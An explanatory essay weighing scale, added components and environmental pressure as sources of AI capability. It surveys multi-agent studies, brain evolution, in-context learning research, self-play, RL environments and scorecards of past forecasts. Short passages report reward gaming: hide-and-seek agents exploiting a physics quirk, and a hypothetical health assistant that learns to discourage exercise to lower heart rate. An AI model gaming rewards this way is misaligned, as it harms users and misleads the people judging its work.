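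The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software bug, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so better planning may not be the whole explanation. Starace turned off the models' reasoning modes, and a model that plans in its chain of thought might gain less from a separate planning stage.

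Developers are training some scaffold functions into models. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such training would replace teams organized by elaborate prompts. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes how, in February 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train a coordinating model to create and direct subagents whose own parameters stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their recursive scaffold. The smaller model's scores in that scaffold rose by a median of 28 percent across four tasks unrelated to the training examples.

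*Recursive Language Models* relies on a Python program to make the calls. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model itself writes special markers to start a subproblem and return its answer, but software outside the network still has to open a fresh context when a call begins and copy back only the answer when it ends.

Alex Zhang, who led the work on recursive models, argues in *Language Models will be Scaffolds* (2026) that future language models will be what people now call scaffolds. He thinks existing networks are far more capable than their usual setups reveal. He and Mollick could both be right, though their views sound opposed. Models can learn to decide what to search for, how to divide a task and when to check their work. Storage, code execution and access to current information still have to come from outside the model, and even mini-SWE-agent provides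 a command line. Written instructions on how to think are the part of scaffolds most likely to disappear.

### Teams of agents

Organizing several copies of a model into a team adds a component, while enlarging the team from ten agents to ten thousand increases scale. The clearest benefit of a team is speed. The software developer Willison quotes Anthropic's account of its research tool, in which a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once. Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex questions.

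Using more tokens should itself improve results, so a fair test gives a team and a single agent the same number of tokens. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and total compute. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question, teams with a coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent, a relative gain equivalent to a rise from 30 to 54 percent. On a planning task in a Minecraft-like game, where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse.

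Splitting a fixed token budget leaves each agent with fewer tokens, and the agents use some of those on messages. They also lose information when they summarize their work for one another. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. That threshold is approximate because the statistical model behind it explains only 37 percent of the variation in results. Still, it suggests that some teams will stop being worthwhile as AI models improve.

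Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while unconnected agents running the same model found 21 using 6.5 million. But the connected agents could search anywhere, and about half the flaws they found were outside the directories assigned to the unconnected agents. Within those directories, both groups used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, so running both was useful.

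Teams do much worse when their members depend on one another. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision that they could get right only by sharing what each one knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an experiment where agents built a game together, 18 of 30 independently picked the same name for their branch of the code. Adding more copies helps little on a hard problem if they would all try the same approach.

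In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that adding agents usually solves more problems in a given time, but that the ability to solve harder problems grows very slowly and may stop growing. He doubts that even a billion copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest questions. He also cites OpenAI's figures on its own research, where tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That comparison covers all AI use, not just teams of agents, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could produce the same result.

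The security test fits Naam's view, since coordination produced more findings but did not clearly reduce the tokens used per finding on the same code. The financial-analysis result is harder to reconcile with his view, because those teams were more accurate at equal compute. However, that gain came from organizing a few agents well, and Naam is mainly concerned with what happens as the number of agents grows. He acknowledges that experimental data is scarce, and extending curves from small teams to a billion agents is very speculative.

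The best-known possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents. It shows that a swarm can be part of a major discovery, but not how much the number of agents mattered. Testing that would require comparing the swarm with a single agent, or with the same number of unconnected copies, using the same total number of tokens.

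## Whether environmental pressure produces new capabilities

In its strong form, the environmental view holds that neither a bigger network nor a cleverer design will develop an ability that nothing in training calls for. The argument has four steps:

1. Abilities are costly. Neurons burn energy, and an artificial network has a limited number of parameters.
2. A system therefore keeps the abilities that its surroundings reward, and loses the others or never develops them.
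3. Extra capacity doesn't change what the surroundings reward. A larger network trained on the same task still faces the same task.
4. New abilities, and the new functional parts that perform them, must therefore come from new demands.

The reasons given imply only that a new ability requires environmental demand, not that demand is enough to produce one. Foxes have hunted rabbits for a very long time, but rabbits have not evolved wings. The argument also assumes that a new ability requires a new component, but a network might learn it by adjusting its existing parameters.

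### What ordinary text already demands

Someone who credits scale can accept that extra capacity creates no new demand for abilities and still argue that it leads to new ones. Text written by millions of people already rewards a wide range of abilities, from spelling to following a proof. A small network can't learn them all, and a larger one can learn more of them from the same text.

Suppose 1,000 separate skills each help a network predict a body of text. The most useful one lowers the loss by 1 unit, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/9, and so on. A network with room for 10 skills learns the 10 most useful and gets 94 percent of the possible reduction in loss. A network with room for 100 gets 99.5 percent. The larger network learns ten times as many skills from the same environment.

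This is the best reply to the environmental argument, but it works better for abilities that people display in writing than for others. A web page about repairing a car usually gives the finished explanation and leaves out the wrong guesses that came before it. Predicting that page rewards knowledge of cars but gives little practice in noticing a mistake and starting again. Training on text can even reward errors. If most people on a forum get a sum wrong, a model that confidently predicts the right answer will have a higher loss on their posts than one that predicts the wrong answer.

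Nobody has a list of the capabilities a model needs to predict human text, so the dispute is hard to settle from language models alone. Animals offer another kind of evidence, because their habitats differ and their brains have changed over hundreds of millions of years.

### The price of a neuron

There is strong biological evidence that abilities require a lot of energy. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in mice, monkeys and humans alike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it needs about 516 kilocalories a day, roughly a quarter of the body's total.

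Herculano-Houzel estimates that the human lineage added about 60 billion neurons after an ancestor the size of an orangutan, and that these neurons need 360 kilocalories a day. An ape would struggle to find that much extra food. She suggests that cooking made the increase possible, because people can eat cooked food faster and get more energy from it. If so, an important step in human evolution resembled a fall in the price of computer chips, because a more plentiful supply of energy made the extra neurons possible, although they still had to be useful.

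Her main finding, that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, also favors scale. She counted neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, which gives more reliable totals than earlier guesses. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that the ratio of neurons in the human cerebral cortex to those in the rest of the brain (excluding the cerebellum) is normal for a primate, and not the highest. According to Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, the region most involved in planning and abstract thought holds the same share of neurons in humans as in other primates. The way the human brain grew may also have been simple. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes its size mainly to a few regulatory changes that extended the fast brain growth of the fetus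 into early infancy.

But primate brains had a design that scaled better. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves also get bigger. The same increase makes a primate brain only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain weighing 1.5 kilograms, like a human one, would have only about 12 billion neurons. The space saved by the primate layout therefore grows with brain size, much as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

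The total number of neurons doesn't determine ability either. Herculano-Houzel predicted in 2013 that humans would turn out to have more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported that an African elephant has 257 billion, three times the human figure. However, 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, possibly because of the elephant's particular sensory and motor needs. The rest of its brain has about 6 billion, whereas the human cortex alone has 16 billion. The elephant's extra neurons may well be a response to its way of life, but they haven't given it greater mathematical ability than humans have.

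### Why brains are not stacks

People who think intelligence grows by adding parts often point to the "triune brain", Paul MacLean's theory that the human brain has a reptilian part for basic functions, an early mammalian part for emotion and a recent mammalian part for reasoning. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes his description of the parts as "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory.

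Neurobiologists discredited the theory long ago, though introductory psychology textbooks still repeat it (*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*). Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, explain that all vertebrates share essentially the same sequence of segments from the forebrain to the spinal cord. Evolution changed how much these segments grew and what they became, but didn't add a new one for mammals or for humans.

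Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, argues that behavior began as simple feedback control. An animal short of nutrients moved at random, which tended to take it somewhere with more nutrients, where it no longer needed to move. Later nervous systems extended this control farther into the animal's surroundings by splitting general mechanisms into more specialized ones. Vertebrates living half a billion years ago already had almost all the basic parts of a mammal's brain. The neocortex, which supports much of human thought, evolved from the dorsal pallium, a region that reptiles and birds also have.

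Cisek's account gives environments a large role. Moving onto land about 400 million years ago brought new demands and opportunities, and the range of behavior expanded greatly. But he stresses that evolution has no goals, and that a change can spread only if an animal can develop it without disrupting the rest of its growth. In mammals, sensory fibers enter the dorsal pallium in a pattern that forms columns, and more columns can be added without much extra wiring. In reptiles and birds, the fibers enter at a different angle. This difference may help explain why only mammals expanded the region into a neocortex, even though all three groups faced life on land.

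### Five steps that depend on one another

Brain functions can build on one another without forming a physical stack, so rejecting the triune brain model doesn't refute functional layering. *Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) proposes a sequence of functions in the human lineage, each building on earlier ones.

| Breakthrough | Animals | What it made possible | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
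| Steering | Early animals with a left and right side | Turning toward food and away from danger | Neurons and muscles |
| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning from reward which actions work | Signals that mark things as good or bad |
| Simulating | Early mammals | Imagining actions before taking them | Mental maps and learning from reward |
| Mentalizing | Early primates | Modeling one's own mind and other minds | Simulating |
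| Speaking | Early humans | Language and music | Mentalizing |

In Bennett's model, when a mouse reaches a fork in a maze, its cortex simulates each path, and an older structure, the basal ganglia, reacts to the simulated outcome as it would to a real one. When a simulated path leads to something good, the mouse goes that way. Planning therefore depends on the older system, which evolved to learn from real rewards and which the cortex trains with simulated ones.

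The primate step is harder to classify as scale or as a new component. The neocortex consists largely of one repeated type of circuit. Bennett suggests that new primate areas perform the same computation as older ones but take the older areas' activity as input, so they model the animal's own intentions instead of the outside world. On this account, the step adds more copies of an existing circuit, which is scaling, but the new input also gives those copies a new function.

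Bennett's account fits Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts better than one might expect. He agrees that human brains are remarkably similar to those of other primates apart from their size, and he attributes language to changes in connections, which cell counts would not detect. But he offers his sequence of five breakthroughs only as a first approximation, and he makes no specific claim about how the brain produces language. He also chose the breakthroughs in hindsight, and someone else could probably divide the same history into three steps or nine.

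### Rewarding smell instead of sight

Imam and colleagues studied the effects of changing demands in both animals and artificial networks. Across 182 mammal species, those with a larger olfactory system tended to have a smaller neocortex, after adjusting for overall brain size (a correlation of −0.63). The nine-banded armadillo, which finds food by smell, has an olfactory system 1.5 times as large as expected and a neocortex 2.8 times smaller than expected.

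Its hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, is also twice the expected size, even though it isn't mainly an organ of smell. The team's explanation is that smell and memory both need connections spread widely across a network, while vision, hearing and touch work best with connections between neighboring points. A developmental change that expands the widely spread wiring therefore enlarges both the hippocampus and the olfactory system.

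To test the idea, they simulated networks with five parts, for vision, touch, hearing, smell and memory. A movable boundary divided a fixed number of units between the two kinds of wiring. In each of 50 rounds, they kept the best-performing networks and made new ones by shifting the boundary at random. Rewarding the networks for identifying smells made the smell part grow and the vision part shrink. The memory part also grew, although the networks were not rewarded for memory.

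The simulation shows that pressure for one ability can enlarge a part that serves another. It couldn't show that pressure creates parts, because the researchers had built in all five and allowed only the boundary to move. The total was also fixed, so one side could gain only if the other lost. Developers of language models can avoid that limit by making the network larger.

### What evolution can't tell us about training

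Evolution shows that later functions can depend on earlier ones, but it does not show that trained networks must develop them in the same order. Language comes last in Bennett's sequence, but language models started with it. They could start there because they learned from text by people who already had the other abilities and had written down some of what those abilities produced.

Evolution and training also work differently. Natural selection relies on useful variations arising at random, while a training algorithm calculates which way to adjust every parameter after each batch. But evolution can gradually change the body and the brain's wiring plan, while ordinary training leaves a network's design unchanged. Training can't add a calculator to a model, for example, but an engineer can quickly connect one.

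Selection also tends to remove neurons that do nothing useful, because they still use energy. A neural network's parameters take the same compute to run whatever abilities they encode, so training puts less pressure on the network to lose unused abilities. Abilities can still compete for space in the network, but only experiments on networks can show how often they do.

### Data that reward learning from context

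GPT-3 could learn a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. This ability, called in-context learning, surprised many people because nobody had designed the training to teach it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause by changing the training data.

They trained small transformers to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, followed by one more for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout the main experiments, so the model could memorize it. If the character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could also copy the label from there. To tell these strategies apart, the team tested the models on characters they had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned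 at random. Memorized labels couldn't help on this test, and guessing between the two would be right half the time.

In-context learning improved when the data were "bursty", meaning that a character tended to appear several times in one sequence. Ordinary text is bursty too. An article may mention an obscure town six times, and the name may not appear again for thousands of pages. In-context learning also improved as the number of character types rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and reflected copies raised it to 12,800. Giving each type several possible labels helped, and so did using drawings by different people. All these changes made memorizing harder or made checking the context more useful.

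These results are good evidence that the environment shapes abilities. The models could have done the whole training task from memory, but they learned from context when the data made that useful. Models that learned more from context also memorized less, which looks like the trade-off that the environmental argument depends on.

In the experiments so far, the two abilities competed, but every type of character was equally common. Chan and colleagues then made a few types very common and most rare, as with words in a language. At one level of inequality, close to that of natural languages, the same model could both memorize common characters and learn new ones from context.

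Learning from context required the right network design as well as the right data. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, with the same number of parameters did not learn from context on the same data, and transformers also failed when the data lacked the right properties.

Later work qualifies the architectural half of this result. *Is Attention Required for ICL?* (2023) tested 13 designs, including recurrent ones, on a range of artificial tasks. It found that all of them could learn from context under some conditions, but they differed greatly in how reliably they did so and how many examples they needed. Attention therefore seems to make the ability much easier to acquire, but not to be strictly necessary.

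### An ability that came and went

If systems keep only the abilities their environment rewards, they should lose any ability that is no longer rewarded. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) observed this in a tiny two-layer transformer with no feedforward modules, using a simpler version of the character task with two labeled examples and a question.

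The network first learned to read the labels from the context. With more training, it switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it recalled the right label from training but used it only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. The researchers detected the switch by exchanging the labels of the two examples. Early in training, the network followed the exchanged labels, but by the end it gave the labels it had memorized.

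The network lost an ability that the data did not favor in the long run, as the environmental argument predicts. Singh and colleagues found that the network had learned this ability, in-context learning, because it shares machinery with the hybrid strategy. In both strategies, the second network layer finds a label in the context and copies it into the answer, and only the first layer's role differs. The hybrid strategy develops slowly, and its partly formed machinery makes in-context learning easy to acquire along the way. In this setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the hybrid strategy.

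The ability was thus a by-product of something else the data rewarded, just as the larger memory part was a by-product of selection for smell in the simulation. This counts against the strong claim that an ability appears only when something requires it. A small change in the data was also enough to make the ability last. The network kept learning from context when one of the examples was the same image as the question, rather than another drawing of the same character.

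Large language models keep their in-context learning, so such losses aren't universal. Their training text constantly introduces new names and facts that a model can learn only from the context.

### Hide-and-seek

In these experiments, researchers set demands that stayed fixed. But when learners compete, each one's progress changes what the others need to do. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, studied this with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and seekers earned them for seeing hiders. The game contained boxes, ramps and walls, but the agents got no reward for touching them.

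At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place away from the shelter. Much later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too. Each strategy created a new problem, so the same simple reward produced six stages of behavior.

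Hide-and-seek is the clearest demonstration that environmental demands can drive new abilities. It also undermines the claim that extra capacity creates no new demand, because when the environment includes other learners, a more capable seeker places new demands on the hiders.

Scale was also necessary. Baker's team varied the batch size, the amount of experience used in each update of the network. With large batches, the agents reached the ramp-locking stage, but with the smallest ones they never did. Variety also mattered. When the researchers randomized the game less, the agents went through fewer stages, and hiders sometimes settled for running away or using a box as a moving shield.

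The results also show that such pressure can be narrow. The agents could already move, push objects and lock them, so "tool use" meant finding new combinations of built-in actions. They could ride a box only because a quirk in the simulated physics let them move it while standing on it. The competition rewarded anything that won, including tricks the designers had not foreseen. Reading would never have been useful in a world of boxes and ramps, so the competition put no pressure on agents to learn it.

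*AgentGarten* (2026) tested pretrained agents in a similar game. One hider and one seeker took turns, saw the game through first-person images generated by a neural network, and used written notes on past rounds to revise their tactics. They quickly reached strategies resembling the main stages seen in 2019, without millions of games of trial and error. The two studies used different rules and graphics, so the speeds aren't directly comparable, and the pretraining data may have included descriptions of the 2019 agents. Still, the result supports the reply about text, since pretraining had given the agents general knowledge that the earlier ones had to discover under pressure.

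### Worlds that generate tasks

The hide-and-seek agents stopped reaching new stages because the game stayed the same. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team instead trained an agent on a huge variety of automatically generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent could then work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error about as quickly as people do.

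The team attributed this to varied tasks, a large attention-based network with a memory, and a curriculum that kept selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Performance improved with larger networks, longer memory and a richer set of tasks, which suggests that both the environment and the network contributed.

The curriculum matters because a task puts pressure on a learner only if the learner sometimes makes progress on it. Likewise, language models trained by reinforcement learning learn nothing from a problem when every attempt fails completely. A set of hard problems may therefore put a lot of pressure on a large model but none on a small one. In practice, extra capacity does create new demands, because a larger model can make progress on more of the tasks in its environment.

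### Training environments for language models

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argued for using environments much more. They think imitating human data is approaching its limits in subjects such as mathematics and programming, partly because developers have already used most of the best material. Human text also can't contain discoveries that no human has made. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated about 100 million more by practicing with a proof checker.

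Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations. The agents would act directly on the world and get their rewards from measured results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, whereas today's models often learn from a person's opinion of the advice.

This argument about environments is compatible with crediting scale. Practice with a checker turns compute into new training data, which is the kind of method Sutton favored in "The Bitter Lesson". AlphaProof also started from human proofs, so its success doesn't show that experience can replace pretraining. And many kinds of work have no checker as strict as a proof checker. For example, an assistant rewarded when its user's heart rate is low might learn to discourage exercise.

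The number of environments a developer must build depends on how far the abilities learned in one carry over to others. A few good environments may be enough if abilities transfer widely, but the developer needs a separate one for every skill it wants if they don't transfer at all.

The most striking positive result comes from *SPIRAL* (Liu, Guertler and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 4-billion-parameter language model by having it play simple games against itself. One was Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. Playing only that game improved the model's mathematics results by 8.6 percent and its general reasoning results by 8.4 percent, more than training it on 25,000 games played by experts. As in hide-and-seek, the opponent improved along with the player. The researchers found that the model had learned habits useful outside poker, such as working through cases one at a time and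 calculating expected values.

Poker contains no algebra, so this ability seems to have spread beyond the demand that produced it, though the model may already have had it. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained a related model on mathematics problems with random rewards. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model had learned in pretraining. They did not work on several other families of models. A convincing test of transfer therefore needs a control group trained on random rewards, and preferably more than one family of models.

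Transfer also depends on the training method. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 open models already tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little elsewhere. The researchers then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone in two ways. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made the model forget general skills. Since the subject was the same in both cases, an environment's content alone does not determine how well skills learned in it transfer.

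Transfer can fail within mathematics too. The models in *OMEGA* learned two skills separately but almost always failed to combine them. These results support the weak form of the environmental view, that an environment's demands strongly influence which abilities become reliable. The safest choice is an environment whose demands closely match the intended use. The results don't support the strong form, because models sometimes improve at things the latest environment didn't require.

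### Selection by the market

AI systems also face a kind of selection after training, since customers keep some and abandon others. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) models this selection mathematically. It gives each system a fitness score made up of capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national rules, with weights that depend on the environment. A Silicon Valley startup might put 0.45 of the weight on capability, while a European bank might put 0.35 on trust and 0.30 on compliance.

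Leaving out an adjustment for numerical precision, their formula for a model with N parameters is:

fitness = w₁[1 − (a/N)^0.076] + w₂T₀e^(−βN^γ) + w₃(b/N)^δ + w₄σ

The first term, capability, rises slowly with model size, as in Kaplan's scaling law. The second and third, trust and affordability, fall as the model grows. The last, compliance, doesn't depend on size. Baciak and colleagues conclude that each environment has a best model size, such as 140 billion parameters for the startup, 45 billion for a regulated European institution and 23 billion for a developing country with little money. They argue that scaling beyond that size makes a model less fit.

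The researchers present this as a proof, but the decline comes from a trust curve that they assumed and nobody measured. Large models are plausibly harder to audit, but they may also make fewer mistakes, which may lead customers to trust them more. The sizes depend on weights and constants that the researchers chose, and they leave full calibration to future work. Their result is better read as a conjecture about what would happen if trust fell with size in this way.

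The formula doesn't quite support the conclusion, even if its assumptions hold. Trust and affordability can't fall below zero. If the cost of a query grows in proportion to the model's size (δ = 1), both are close to zero for a large enough model and can barely fall further. Capability is still rising, so fitness starts to climb again. Whether it ever passes the earlier peak depends on the constants.

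Another part of the model defines trust as the probability that no incident has happened in any deployment. If one interaction in a million goes wrong, a service with 700 million interactions a week would have a trust score of e^(−700), effectively zero, after one week. ChatGPT is Baciak and colleagues' example of a service with that many interactions, yet it has kept growing. Institutions evidently tolerate some failures, especially small ones that the provider fixes.

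They also argue that a team of small specialized models can beat one large general model. Their formula multiplies fitness by 1 + ηρ/√K, where K is the number of agents, ρ measures how much they communicate and η is a positive constant. Since no term can be negative, the formula implies that teamwork never reduces fitness. Kim and colleagues' teams are a direct counterexample, because they did much worse than a single agent on step-by-step planning.

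The basic idea of market selection is still reasonable. Hospitals and programmers want different things, so companies that serve both have reasons to offer different products. But customers choose among systems that already exist. A company can respond to their preferences by building a smaller model or buying new training tasks, and the model's abilities then depend on whether the training works.

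## How predictions based on each view have fared

Some forecasts based on these views are now old enough to check. The skeptical ones often combine two claims. One is that larger training runs would stop bringing much improvement. The other is that developers would need to add something besides scale to reach human-level AI. If a larger model does much better than its predecessor, the first claim hasn't come true. The second is much harder to test, because no leading company has kept the same design and training method and changed only the scale.

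### Marcus and the wall

In a March 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits". DeepMind had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that extra size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus also argued that the scaling laws measure word prediction rather than comprehension, and that they might stop holding.

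His warning about scaling limits looked wrong within about a year. GPT-4, which came mainly from a larger pretraining run, appeared in March 2023 and scored 21 points above InstructGPT on the ECI. Part of the problem was that his evidence included Gopher, a large DeepMind model that the smaller Chinchilla soon beat. Some of the apparent limit on scaling therefore came from dividing compute badly between model size and training data.

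Marcus also wrote of "diminishing returns", a forecast that is almost certain to be right because the scaling laws themselves predict a smaller drop in loss from each further tenfold increase in compute. A useful forecast has to specify how quickly returns will diminish.

Marcus spent much of the essay arguing for hybrids of deep learning and symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software. He cited a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1 at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time.

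The case for hybrids has held up better. Leading models now run code and use proof checkers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean is symbol manipulation in Marcus's sense. A defender of scale can reply that proof checkers are much older than these results, and that the neural network is what changed. The proof can't show which view is right, because nobody knows what the same network would have achieved without such software.

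Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. That description covers his argument for hybrids but omits his suggestion that scaling was already near its limits, the part that events contradicted.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

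In late 2024, anonymous employees told reporters that the next models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointing. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model was also progressing slowly, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. One explanation was a shortage of good new text to train on. OpenAI had tried using AI-generated text, but this made Orion too similar to earlier models.

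OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "there is no wall". Dario Amodei of Anthropic also saw no sign that progress was leveling off, but said it could stop at any time.

The reports about Orion were accurate. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which scored 11 points above GPT-4, about half the gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4. An 11-point gain is still substantial, so the larger training run helped, but less than OpenAI had hoped.

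The reports were wrong as a forecast of slower AI progress. All three companies were already shifting their efforts toward fine-tuning and multi-step reasoning, and the best ECI scores rose faster than before. The disappointment with pretraining didn't last, since OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026. The episode shows that adding a component can be a better investment than another large pretraining run, though pretraining might also have reached the same abilities.

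### Aschenbrenner's three drivers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast that combines scale with new components. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which he published in June 2024 as the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year and that better algorithms were adding the same factor again. Together, they would multiply effective compute by about ten each year.

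Aschenbrenner's third driver was "unhobbling", meaning the removal of restrictions that keep a model from using its abilities. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* lists his examples, including training on human feedback, chains of thought and scaffolds. Most of these are functional components in the sense used here. Aschenbrenner expected them to turn chatbots into agents that could do a remote worker's job. He estimated a total gain of 3 to 6 orders of magnitude over four years but gave no probabilities. *Summary of Situational Awareness* notes that he named a shortage of data as one risk.

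Delisle (2025), in a retrospective also titled *Situational Awareness*, checked the essay's numbers after a year and found they mostly held up, though he called the work "inherently noisy". A later scorecard, *Situational Awareness*, graded eight of the essay's predictions in mid-2026. It found three on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, that open-source models would fade. That prediction would have made more sense if companies could keep new components secret, but DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning training four months after o1-preview appeared. *How did Leopold do?*, a March 2026 assessment that relied mostly on Claude's analysis, called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the assessment was $60 billion.

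His forecast for agents has largely come true, but his forecast for AGI is still unresolved. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz (November 2026) wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

Not all of the drivers behaved as Aschenbrenner expected. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Three and a half years of growth at the rate he projected would bring a leading model to about 10^27, yet Anthropic says most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, which also suggests that much of the progress in those years came from what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. Because his forecast added three drivers together, the total could be right even if the estimates for each driver were wrong, so its success is weak evidence about which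 driver matters most.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to research, "just with big computers". In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. A year earlier he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s, so the dates are approximate.

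His main reason was that models generalize much worse than people. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and then, when told about it, bring back the first. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and talented learners to a student who does well after 100 hours. He also suspected that companies design reinforcement-learning tasks to resemble benchmarks, which would raise scores more than usefulness.

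Sutskever said that 100 times the scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that current methods would keep improving and eventually "peter out". He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

Progress showed no sign of petering out in the following year. The Riemann proof is also hard to explain as preparation for a test, since there was no existing solution to train on. But proofs can be checked automatically, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for reinforcement learning. A better test of Sutskever's concern would be whether a model can learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of a colleague's comments, as people do.

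Sutskever also argued that research doesn't need the largest computers. The experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 chips each. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. The experiments on mixture-of-experts support Patel's point, since a lab that could test only the smallest sizes would have rejected that design.

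### Companies betting on something else

Investors have put billions of dollars into companies that expect current language models to fall short. The publication Transformer describes several of these companies in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The table also draws on forecasts from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*.

| Company and founder | Approach | Reason | Reported funding | Public results |
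|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | World models, which learn from video and physical interaction | Text can't teach a model enough about cause and effect | $1.03 billion | Theory papers |
| World Labs, Fei-Fei Li | World models of spaces that users can explore | AI needs to understand physical space | $1 billion in 2026 | An interactive video generator |
| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Experience can go beyond what people know | $1.1 billion | None |
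| Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever | Undisclosed | Current models generalize poorly | About $8 billion | None |
| Unreasonable Labs, Yuan Cao | A language model joined to symbolic reasoning | A fixed network only recombines what it has stored | $13.5 million | A design for a strong, light sheet |

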